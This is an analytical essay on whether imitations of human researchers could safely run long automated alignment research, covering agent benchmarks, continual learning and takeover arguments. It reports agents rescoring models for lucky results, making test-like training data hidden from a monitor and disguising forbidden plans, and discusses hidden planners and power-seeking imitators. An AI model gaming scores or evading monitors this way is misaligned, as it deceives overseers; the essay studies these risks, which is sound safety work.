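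METR's tests are also weighted toward work that a computer can grade, and the group has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially on a test suite with much longer tasks. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment researchers do both kinds of work, and mistakes in it are harder to notice than a failed test, so they may go uncorrected for longer.

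Another METR experiment measured how much agents achieve as they spend more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human contributors need about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1 percent. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimates that the best agent was more cost-effective than a person only up to a budget of about $3,300. Such diminishing returns limit the value of longer runs, but they don't require compounding errors, since an agent may simply run out of good ideas.

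### Agents that do alignment research

The work of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers comes closest to what imitated researchers would do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how these agents worked on ten known faults of language models, such as deception, flattery of the user and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of results, choose a method, describe it in a short paper and write the code. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.

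The score for each of three to five safety tests was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test fails to improve. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one more test hidden from the agents.

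On the hidden tests, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

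Errors had little chance to build up in this study. A bad idea used up only about half an hour of an agent's training time, the leaderboard kept the best method so far, and the scores came from outside the agent. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with a file of notes on earlier attempts instead of the whole history. The same approach also worked over a longer period, when two teams of 12 agents each spent a week on larger models and reduced all ten faults together. These results show that long automated research can work when every step has a quick, trustworthy test, but a researcher choosing a new direction may wait months to learn whether she chose well.

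Over a run, the agents' methods became more complicated for every fault, but among methods from the same stage, the more complicated ones did not tend to score better. All ten winning methods also made the target model worse at following explicit instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check on general abilities, which could reliably detect only losses of about 11 to 13 points. An agent that works towards a score can thus cause damage that the score does not measure, without breaking any rule.

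Some agents did break the rules. After the runs, a monitor searched every record, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. The kinds overlapped:

- In 26 cases, an agent scored the same model again in the hope of a luckier result. One agent called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
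- In 10 cases, an agent made training data that copied the format of a test and tried to hide this from the monitor.
- In 8 cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

Repeating a noisy test can raise a model's score because the best of ten scores for an unchanged model will be about 1.5 standard deviations above its average. One lucky repeat reached the top three on its leaderboard, but that method was already effective, and none of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. If the 39 cases were spread evenly, a search through 150 methods would contain three or four, so the rate, though low per attempt, makes some cheating likely in almost every long run. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent more focused on reward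 might tamper with the scoring itself.

### From agents to imitators

An imitator could do worse than these agents on long tasks, because reinforcement learning gives an agent practice at recovering from its own mistakes and behaviour cloning does not. Of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested, the ones that answered without reasoning repeated their errors, and these probably resemble an imitator most. They are still an imperfect guide, because their developers had trained them to follow instructions and had not trained them on daily records of a person correcting her own mistakes.

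An imitator could also do better than an agent rewarded for its results. A careful researcher rarely scores the same model ten times and reports the best result, and an accurate imitation of her would do it just as rarely. Rewarding results can teach an agent to do it more often than any of the people it first learned from. METR has to search its agents' runs for similar tricks and rescore the runs that used them before it publishes a time horizon.

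The failures of current agents therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on an imitator's failures. A 12-hour horizon also measures whether the agent finished the task, which it may have done in a way no researcher would. The planted-error experiment would be a better test of an imitator. Engineers could insert the misread result into a real log, then have the imitator and the researcher each continue from the same point. If she usually went back to the raw scores within a few days and the imitator usually did not, the difference would directly measure how much longer its mistakes last than hers.

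## Can an imitator copy the way a researcher learns over months?

An imitator whose weights stay fixed after training probably can't copy months of a researcher's learning in full. It can read its own notes and act on them, but experts disagree about how far notes can replace the lasting changes that learning makes in a brain. An imitator that doesn't learn also becomes less like the researcher over time, because she keeps learning. If she discovers in March that her results on small models don't carry over to large ones, an imitator that still plans as she did in February won't take that into account.

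### Learning that changes the learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued against such imitators in March 2026. His examples of real learners are the human brain and two game-playing programs: the deep Q network, which learned Atari games by trial and error, and AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Both programs have a rule for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing their weights so that later actions are better. With enough practice, they go from random play to expert skill without copying an expert. Byrnes thinks the brain works in broadly the same way. He argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

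Training an imitator of such a learner involves two learning algorithms. The first adjusts the imitator's weights and stops when training ends. The second is the demonstrator's own, which changes the demonstrator's weights over millions of steps. The imitator would have to mimic this second algorithm with its own weights fixed, using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context.

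Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator, with unlimited computing power to search all possible programs, would find the demonstrator's learning algorithm and run it. Real training searches only among transformers with fixed weights and settles on the closest one, so the model is misspecified. He thinks it can imitate a person today, and the same person after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the learning during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field nobody has written about. He makes an exception for very short periods, because a transformer can mimic a few steps of weight updates in its activations.

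### A student that should overtake its teacher

Byrnes's first test is to let a transformer watch a deep Q network learn the Atari game Breakout, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. The real network would keep improving over the next 10 million moves and find strategies it had never used. Byrnes predicts the transformer would not, even if all 10 million moves fitted into its context.

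In a 2025 exchange with Cole Wyeth, he used chess instead. Engineers would train AlphaZero to an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, train a transformer on the record of its progress, and ask whether the frozen transformer could continue to 3500. A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003

per game. The imitator would therefore have to become good enough to take about 997 points in 1,000 games from the best player in its training data.

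The closest experiment is algorithm distillation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning programs improving at many related tasks and trained a transformer to predict the programs' actions. This is behaviour cloning, but the input at each step includes the program's observations, actions and rewards from several earlier attempts. Because the programs perform better later in each recording, a model has to predict their improvement to predict their actions accurately.

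The researchers then froze the transformer and gave it new tasks, starting with an empty context. In Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal, it found the goal by trial and error and returned to it in later episodes. It also learned a maze that it saw only as images and a task with a hidden key and door. The key-and-door task has 6,561 versions, and fewer than 2,000 of them were in the training data. A transformer trained on expert play alone failed to learn in most of these settings. Near-perfect learning required a context that covered two to four episodes.

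A pure imitator with fixed weights can get better with experience if its demonstrations show somebody learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this unsurprising, since a network trained to imitate learning algorithms should behave like one. This is another reason to train an imitator of a researcher on working logs rather than published papers. Length is a problem, because an "episode" of research may last a year. Five years of log entries at 400 tokens per working day come to only about 500,000 tokens, but everything the researcher read in that time would be far longer. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) proposes repeatedly compressing old history into a fixed-size memory.

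The transformer may have learned little about learning. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* points out that the Dark Room tasks differ only in which of 81 squares holds the goal. A short rule would be enough for them: if an earlier episode ended in a reward, go to where it ended, and otherwise wander. The rule also explains why the expert-trained version failed. It had never seen an episode without a reward, so it had no examples of what to do after such an episode.

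In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the imitator had to choose repeatedly among ten levers. The rewards came mostly from odd-numbered levers in training and mostly from even-numbered ones in the test, yet the imitator learned almost as well as the algorithm it had copied. But trying the levers and returning to the ones that give rewards is not a complicated procedure either.

Byrnes has a different objection, that the imitator never surpasses the programs it learned from. Laskin and colleagues trained the original programs until they stopped improving, and those programs ended slightly ahead of the imitator. The imitator learned from less experience, but so would a person who had already watched a friend finish the game. Byrnes suggests ending the recordings well before the original programs reach their best and checking whether the imitator keeps improving. One participant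 in the discussion of his argument reports a tiny version of this test, in which a network imitated 50 steps of a lever-choosing algorithm and went on learning until step 100. But that algorithm only tracks how often it tried each lever and what it earned, while AlphaZero adjusts about 30 million weights.

Language models may also learn less from the outcomes in their context than they appear to. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models their own earlier attempts at a task, each with its score. The models improved, but they improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores so that the worst attempts had the highest marks. In a second experiment, six models received a fixed set of earlier attempts at programming problems. Of the 360 model-problem pairs, 14 showed an improvement that depended on the true scores, 133 showed an improvement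 that did not depend on them, and 213 showed no improvement.

Much of the effect was copying. Seeing the attempts raised the share of new programs that matched one of them from 16 to 34 percent. When the attempts had no scores, the model's copying of the worst one rose from 0.7 to 3.1 percent, and its copying of the best rose from 1.1 to 1.8 percent. Adding true scores shifted the copying slightly towards the best attempt. These were small and medium-sized models reading raw records, so the largest models may do better. An imitated researcher with the same habit would learn from her log what she tends to do, but very little about what had worked.

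### A textbook the model has never seen

In his second test, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, let alone extend the subject. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and one about matrices depends on further unfamiliar ideas. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, but a student's brain would change over the weeks or months she would need with the same books, and sentences that had meant nothing to her would start to make sense.

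One reply is that the model can write notes to itself. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many ideas it can build on each other in a single pass. But when it writes a token, the result of the last layer becomes input to the first. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore carry out a million steps in sequence. Each token carries little information, less than 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000, but people also use words to pass on mathematics.

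Another reply relies on stored activations. The software keeps some of the numbers that each layer computed for earlier tokens, and the model uses them when it processes later ones. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes an explanation, the activations stored at the end of that explanation could represent the new concept for the rest of the run, much as updated weights would.

Byrnes answers that information in these stores never flows from later layers back to earlier ones. The first layers therefore always start from shallow material, and a hard-won insight can reach them only as written words. He says those words are just more textbook material, and the textbook already explained matrices. His main opponent on this point responds that a model could write explanations suited to itself and try new ones when earlier ones fail. The opponent accepts that current models do this badly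 and that ordinary training on text may never produce the ability, but thinks reinforcement learning could.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) offers some support for that last point. It describes a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained by reinforcement learning across several attempts at each task. On unfamiliar mazes, the model succeeded in 55 percent of third attempts, compared with 45 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 22 percent for the original model. But this result is little help to anyone who wants a pure imitator, which would not have that training. A researcher's brain changes as she works, so a note like "same problem as in March" may be all she needs. An imitator that copied her note-taking faithfully, without having changed in the same way, would leave itself notes that are too short.

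The way agents keep notes does affect long runs. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compares three ways of storing past attempts for agents that search for better solutions to a problem. During the first tenth of a run, 35 to 36 percent of attempts set a new record under all three. Later, agents with a short digest of each attempt's strategy and outcome set new records about 18 percent more often than agents with the standard setup, even though their notes took up a third less space. The digests covered 42 attempts on average. They are useful, but remembering which of 42 strategies failed is easier than learning a new concept.

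According to Byrnes, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The closest test may be in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which describes a model trained on text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues gave a series of such models a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. The models solved some problems, and larger ones did slightly better, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The result fits Byrnes's prediction but is only weak evidence for it, because a few examples help much less than a textbook and talkie is small, with 13 billion parameters.

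*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave larger models a fairer test. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that could not have been in the models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Ten leading models given the documents solved an average of 17.2 percent of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. A model tested without the documents solved less than 1 percent. The hardest category, which is the closest to research and includes working out laws from experimental data, had an average of 11.8 percent. These scores date from February 2026, and newer models may do considerably better. The scores still show that models with fixed weights can learn something new from a document and use it, which Byrnes's argument allows for only within narrow limits.

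There has since been stronger evidence from mathematics against the broad version of his view. In the discussion of his March argument, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

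Finding a new construction is a smaller achievement than founding a new field, and the model could draw on decades of published complexity theory. OpenAI also trains its models with reinforcement learning, so this one was not a pure imitator. The proof is good evidence that an AI system can get well beyond what people have written, but much weaker evidence that a model could learn to do so by predicting what people write.

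### Where Byrnes and Wyeth part

The 2025 exchange began with Wyeth's plan for making AI smarter in small, safe steps. A person would work with a slightly smarter AI advisor, engineers would train an imitator on the pair's behaviour, and the imitator would then work with an even smarter advisor. The plan relies on Cohen and Hutter's claim, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Byrnes objected that the first imitator would lack the person's ability to learn, and that no advisor could make up for this. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human would learn too.

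Byrnes said that by that reasoning, a sufficiently good imitation of AlphaZero should also learn. But AlphaZero improves by playing tens of millions of games, querying its network thousands of times for each move and updating its weights after the games. He thought the only realistic way to reproduce this was to build AlphaZero or something very similar. Another participant outlined how a language model could write out a few hundred board positions with estimated values, revise the estimates by looking ahead, and then train on the revised ones. Byrnes didn't particularly object to this, because the last step changes the model's weights.

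Wyeth agreed that a present-day transformer would fail the chess test. But he expected that language models would need a solution to continual learning to reach human-level intelligence, and that it would also work for imitators. Byrnes said a model with that addition would only partly be a product of imitation. Wyeth answered that he meant a system trained solely to imitate, with better algorithms that stay faithful for longer. He thought a future imitator could even pass the chess test if given a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero played.

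Wyeth and Byrnes came closer to agreement in a later discussion. Wyeth agreed that learning within the context, without weight updates, would probably not be enough. He now proposed that engineers start with a strong learning algorithm and adjust it until it learns as the human does. While it runs, the system would update its weights, or something equally rich, in the way it has learned to. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle, if human learning is among the algorithms the engineers search.

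Their remaining disagreement is mostly about practicality. Byrnes notes that searching for learning algorithms takes a lot of compute, because testing each candidate means running it. Even ambitious searches have covered only about 100 bits' worth of choices, far less than it takes to specify a learning algorithm. Wyeth sees no reason in principle why it can't be done, and leans towards thinking that small changes to current methods, such as occasionally retraining a model on its own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning. On present evidence, Byrnes has the better case about frozen transformers, but there is little evidence about the systems Wyeth has in mind, because nobody has built one.

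### Standing still or adding a learner

For a long project, engineers therefore have two unattractive options. One is to keep the weights fixed and accept that the imitator falls behind. Suppose that each month, what the researcher learns changes how she would make 2 percent of her decisions, and that the imitator learns none of it. After t months, the share of decisions on which they differ is

1 − 0.98^t,

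or about 22 percent after a year. Added up over the first year, the differences amount to about 1.5 months' worth of decisions, and over two years to 5.2 months' worth. Doubling the run multiplies the total by about 3.6, close to the fourfold increase that permanent errors cause in the worst case, although the imitator has made no mistake that its original training could have prevented. Notes would reduce the gap, and some of the differences would be harmless. The growth is slow at first, so this option may be acceptable for a run of a few weeks.

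The other option is to let the weights keep changing, which requires a rule for changing them. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If its developers then train it by reinforcement learning, with the game score as the reward, it will soon stop being kind. An AI imitating a researcher, if rewarded for the number of positive results it produced, might just as quickly lose the researcher's scruples about rerunning a noisy test.

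Retraining the imitator on its own log looks safer, because the training objective is still to predict the next token. But if the log is a fair sample from the model's own probabilities, q, and the model sees the same context as when it wrote the text, training on its own words has no effect on average:

Σ q(x) ∇log q(x) = ∇ Σ q(x) = 0.

The sum covers every text x the model might have written, and ∇ measures how a quantity changes with the weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average push on the weights is zero. The model can learn from experimental results in the log, since those come from outside. It can also learn to immediately reach a conclusion that first took it pages of reasoning. But if that conclusion rests on a misread result, training puts the mistake into the weights, and deleting the log entry won't remove it. To favor the entries that led to good research,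 engineers need a way to identify them, which brings back a second objective.

Any argument that imitation is safe must then also cover the added learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a model's goals could change after release. Developers could lose control over how the model generalizes from what it learns, the model could revise its aims by reasoning about them, or goals could spread between copies through shared memory. The last doesn't require changing the weights, so it could also affect frozen imitators that read each other's notes.

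A model that keeps learning is also harder to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that evaluators normally examine a fixed model, and their results hold until the developer releases the next version. If the model keeps learning, it changes without a new release, and may behave differently on day 200 than when it passed its tests on day one. Chan writes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many alignment techniques also assume a model that doesn't change.

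Even Wyeth's ideal imitator, which learns exactly as the human does, would only be as trustworthy as that human would become. Wyeth doubts that anyone could faithfully imitate a human for a thousand years, partly because no human has lived that long and it isn't clear what a correct imitation would look like.

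## Does an imitator that drifts become useless or dangerous?

A drifting imitator is more likely to become useless than dangerous. Most departures from a researcher's behaviour damage the imitator's skills as well as its character, and a model that repeats itself or writes broken sentences can't carry out a plan. An imitator would be dangerous if it kept or exceeded the researcher's competence but lost her aims and limits. Ordinary training doesn't rule this out, and it gives the least protection in situations no researcher has faced.

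### Why a takeover would be a bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter argue in *AI Magazine* (November 2025) that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. Because training pushes imitators towards being indistinguishable from humans, Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show carefully how the training would fail. They do see a risk of extinction from agents that plan over the long term and use reinforcement learning to become as competent as possible.

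Cohen and Hutter answer several arguments that involve a hidden planner. In one, based on work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, part of the network has its own goal. It imitates well during training so that the training algorithm doesn't change it, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network would also need a part that works out what the human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job would be to approve that part's output, which requires no planning. Training would therefore tend to reuse the planner's parameters for something that improves prediction. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design. It also offers no protection once the weights are frozen, because training can no longer remove a remaining planner. However, such a planner would result from a fault in training rather than from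 drift.

The assumption that an advanced imitator imitates well is also less safe over long runs. It is plausible for an afternoon's work, but by the second year of an isolated run, the log may look like nothing in the training record, and the imitation may already be poor. If so, we can't expect the imitator to avoid a takeover just because a takeover would be a poor imitation. A weaker reason to doubt a takeover is that very few of the ways to imitate badly lead to one. Seizing control takes a long series of competent steps towards one goal, and random mistakes rarely produce such a series. The danger therefore depends on whether anything would push the drift towards a takeover.

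In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, the commenter Matthew accepts the conclusion but finds the argument weak. Matthew argues that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what people would do with that much power. The commenter would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people wanted $10 trillion without others' broad consent, and thinks imitators are safe mainly because they won't be very powerful. A defender of the paper replies that most people lose interest in extra wealth long before that point, that they usually gain power gradually, and that anyone who wants praise needs other people to be alive.

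The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. Most people would probably oppose human extinction whatever position they were in, but someone who opposes extinction could still be a tyrant. An imitator working at ten times human speed might also gain abilities that the researcher never had, so her log can't show how she would use them. Another commenter points out that some people want mass death or extinction. Engineers can avoid imitating such people by choosing the demonstrator carefully, although the general text used in the first stage of training will contain some of their writing.

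### What a small divergence allows

How much room training leaves for inhuman acts depends on the direction of the KL divergence. With p for the researcher's distribution over whole runs and q for the imitator's, suppose that a certain act has probability a in her runs and b in the imitator's. However the two behave otherwise,

D(p‖q) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

D(q‖p) ≥ b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

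If she would never do it, a is zero and the first line becomes D(p‖q) ≥ −log(1 − b). The imitator's probability b can then be as high as 1 − e^(−D), which is 63 percent for a divergence of one nat. But D(q‖p) is infinite for any b above zero, so if it is finite, the imitator would never do it either.

The table shows the highest probability an imitator could assign to an act that the researcher would commit in one run out of a billion.

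| Total divergence over the run | If it is D(p‖q), human to imitator | If it is D(q‖p), imitator to human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 63% | 6% |
| 5 nats | 99% | 27% |
| 20 nats | almost 100% | 97% |

Training on log loss controls only D(p‖q), where p is the researcher's distribution over what to write and q is the imitator's. Log loss barely penalizes the imitator for giving a small probability to something the researcher would never write, because this takes very little probability away from the things she does write. To reduce D(q‖p) directly, engineers would need to know how likely she was to write each thing the imitator writes, and her records don't contain that information.

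These are worst cases, and much of a real model's divergence could come from harmless habits like the extra semicolons. But even the better guarantee weakens over a long run. At 0.001 nats per token, the total divergence reaches 20 nats after 50 working days, and by then neither direction gives much protection against a one-in-a-billion act. To stay within one nat over a year of 100,000 tokens, the imitator would have to differ from her by no more than 0.00001 nats per token.

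Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 percent is much more worrying than a rise from 1 to 2 percent. People keep truly devastating events rare, and may have a very good reason for never doing a particular thing. Most of the theory misses this because its guarantees assume a limit on how much one run can lose.

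One proposed imitator is designed to err on the side of safety. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human for help. A setting, α, determines how implausible a model must become before the imitator ignores it. If one model matches the human exactly and starts with weight w, then it always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it stays, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would.

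The total probability of an act the human would never commit is therefore at most α/w, however long the run. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's toy example, there are about half a million candidates and α is 10^(−14). If all candidates start with equal weight, the limit is about five in a billion.

The guarantee is far weaker for acts that are merely rare. With the same settings and a run of 32,768 steps, the formula can rule out an act only if the probability that the human would take it is below roughly one in 10^(10^19). More careful mathematics might improve this. The requirement that one candidate match the human exactly is harder to meet, and almost certainly fails for a real researcher.

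### Strange acts in new situations

Inhuman acts are hard to exclude even for an ideal learner. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study a Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could have produced the human's record, gives more weight to shorter programs and averages their predictions. One candidate always acts as the researcher would. Another acts exactly as she would until some event that has never happened before, and then does something else. Both fit her record perfectly, so the record can't separate them. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight relative to the first is

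2^(−Δ).

For Δ = 20, this is about one in a million. Simpler strange behaviour needs fewer extra bits, so the imitator is less able to exclude it. Cohen and colleagues argue that ruthlessly maximizing a score is simple in this sense, because a short program can describe the score and a search for the best way to raise it.

More data helps surprisingly little. Each new event in the record rules out the candidates that would have changed their behaviour when it occurred, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A long run produces such events by itself. For example, if the longest log in the training data covers five years, the first day of year six is unprecedented and takes only a few words to describe. An imitator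 that has drifted may encounter something unprecedented every day.

If an imitator gives a strange behaviour a weight of one in a million, the danger is small as long as the imitator only samples from its predictions. The danger grows if developers add reinforcement learning, because an agent that earns more reward from that behaviour can seek it out. Developers often penalize the agent for diverging from the imitator, but switching to that behaviour adds only about 14 nats of divergence, once.

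An agent that stays close to an imitator also isn't guaranteed to be close to the human. Suppose the human never does a certain thing, while the imitator and the agent both do it in 1 percent of runs and otherwise behave exactly as she does. D(p‖q) from her to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, and the divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the agent to her is infinite.

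Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, in conversations of up to 256 tokens. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

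When allowed a total of 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then went silent too, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the same total limit, the silences were at least as frequent.

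A behaviour that uses 10 nats has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly stay silent after a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent was therefore probably further from real people than from the model that imitated them. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons.

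The experiment shows how a model reading its own output can settle into a pattern that few people would keep up. Reinforcement learning led the model into it here, but in a long run by a pure imitator, a few unlucky samples might be enough. The pattern was a condescending silence, which is not catastrophic, and the experiment doesn't show that dangerous plans are simple.

In a LessWrong discussion of the experiment and its theory, one reader doubts that imitation is at a special disadvantage in new situations, because a model that can work out what would earn a reward can probably work out what normal behaviour would be too. Another answers that people can judge results even where they couldn't describe normal behaviour. For example, they would reward a cure for malaria even if no person would plausibly have taken the steps that led to it. The second argument is stronger in the case of research,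 which often aims at results that nobody yet knows how to reach. An imitator may learn very little from a researcher's old logs about how she would act after a breakthrough.

### Broken text and confident mistakes

The incoherence and repetition that researchers have measured in language models would make an imitator useless, but both are easy to notice. A program that checks each day's log for unusual entropy or repeated phrases would catch most cases.

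*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives some reason to expect incoherence from more capable systems too. It divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not, and measures incoherence as the share due to variance. This share rose as models reasoned for longer on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks for agents and safety tests, though larger reasoning budgets and combining several answers reduced it. Failures due mostly to bias would look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while failures due mostly to variance would look like industrial accidents.

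This is only mildly reassuring about imitated researchers, because bias can grow even as variance makes up a larger share of the error. If total error grows from 10 units to 40 and variance's share rises from 50 to 75 percent, the error due to bias still doubles, from 5 units to 10. Industrial accidents can also kill people. An imitator that can delete files or run laboratory equipment could do serious damage through a few hours of confused actions, without pursuing any goal.

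A fluent mistake like the misread result is harder to catch than a breakdown, and it can be dangerous if the research is about AI safety. For example, an imitator might report that a monitoring program catches 99 percent of another AI system's sabotage attempts when it actually catches 90 percent. Developers who rely on the report would expect one in 100 attempts to get through instead of ten.

### Planning without the researcher's limits

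Drift would be much more dangerous if the imitator became a better planner than the researcher. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model trained on human decisions should learn roughly the process that produces them, including planning, but probably not exactly. A person might plan only so far ahead, or stop caring about gains beyond some point, and the model might learn to plan without those limits. Such a planner could have reasons to gather resources and resist interference whatever its final goal. Krueger is quite uncertain how serious the problem is, and accepts that an approximate copy of the human may be good enough.

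Michael Cohen answered in an online exchange that the human record would rule this planner out almost immediately, because for most goals a superhuman planner would try to take over the world or do something similarly drastic, and nothing like that appears in the record. A Bayesian predictor might still consider human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal, but Cohen doesn't expect that to be catastrophic. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of neural networks, which may learn to plan in general before they learn the particular limits of human planning, and could be dangerous in between.

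Cohen and Hutter add that a predictor has to explain all of its training data, and that a model that plans like a human in most situations and optimally in a few special ones would be a strangely cumbersome explanation. An advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change that would make the model more accurate.

Engineers would start an imitated researcher's run only after training had ended, so the period that worries Krueger should be over. But the imitator can learn from the record only the limits the researcher reached. Suppose she always had eight processors and used them all. Her log is consistent with both a person who would be happy with 80 and a planner that would take 80,000 if it could. The difference has no effect while the imitator has eight processors, but it starts to matter if a successful run leads the laboratory to give the imitator control of more.

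Cohen's reply therefore works best where the researcher could have taken more money, access or influence and chose not to. A long record of ordinary work contains many such choices. For example, she could have borrowed a colleague's password whenever she ran short of processors. But the record can't include choices about powers she never came close to having, which was Matthew's objection.

### When the model predicts an AI author

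John Wentworth also warns that a very good predictor, asked for an essay from 2050, might conclude that AI will have taken over the world by then. The most likely text under a researcher's name would then come from a superhuman AI pretending to be the researcher, and presumably trying to influence readers in ways that help bring about the takeover. A predictor that generalizes less well would avoid this problem but might return nothing useful. Nobody knows how wide the range is between generalizing too poorly to be useful and generalizing well enough to cause this problem, so Wentworth thinks it is safer to ask for writing from the near future.

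He also argues that imitation can improve humanity's chances only by a limited amount. Suppose a model assigns a 1-in-32 probability to humanity surviving advanced AI. Asking it for work from a world that survived then means selecting one future in 32, which takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of selection. At 20 bits, or about one chance in a million, most of the surviving futures would be bizarre ones in which an asteroid or a nuclear war had stopped AI development, and hardly any would contain researchers working in peace.

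A commenter replied that a condition can be improbable without being strange. A particular sequence of 20 rainy and sunny days also has a chance of about one in a million if rain and sun are equally likely, but predicting what comes next is no harder than usual. This is a fair objection to measuring the risk in bits, since the risk depends more on which explanations a request makes likely. Unlike the weather sequence, a request for work from a world that narrowly avoided disaster favors odd explanations.

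The same problem could develop slowly in a long run. The dates in the log advance, and the log accumulates signs that no person wrote it, such as a lack of weekends and far too many experiments per day. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the author is an AI, and each of ten independent signs is twice as likely to appear if that is true. Together, the signs multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, making them about even. Roughly half of the model's probability then goes to what an AI would write next. The imitator's small departures from the researcher would count as further signs.

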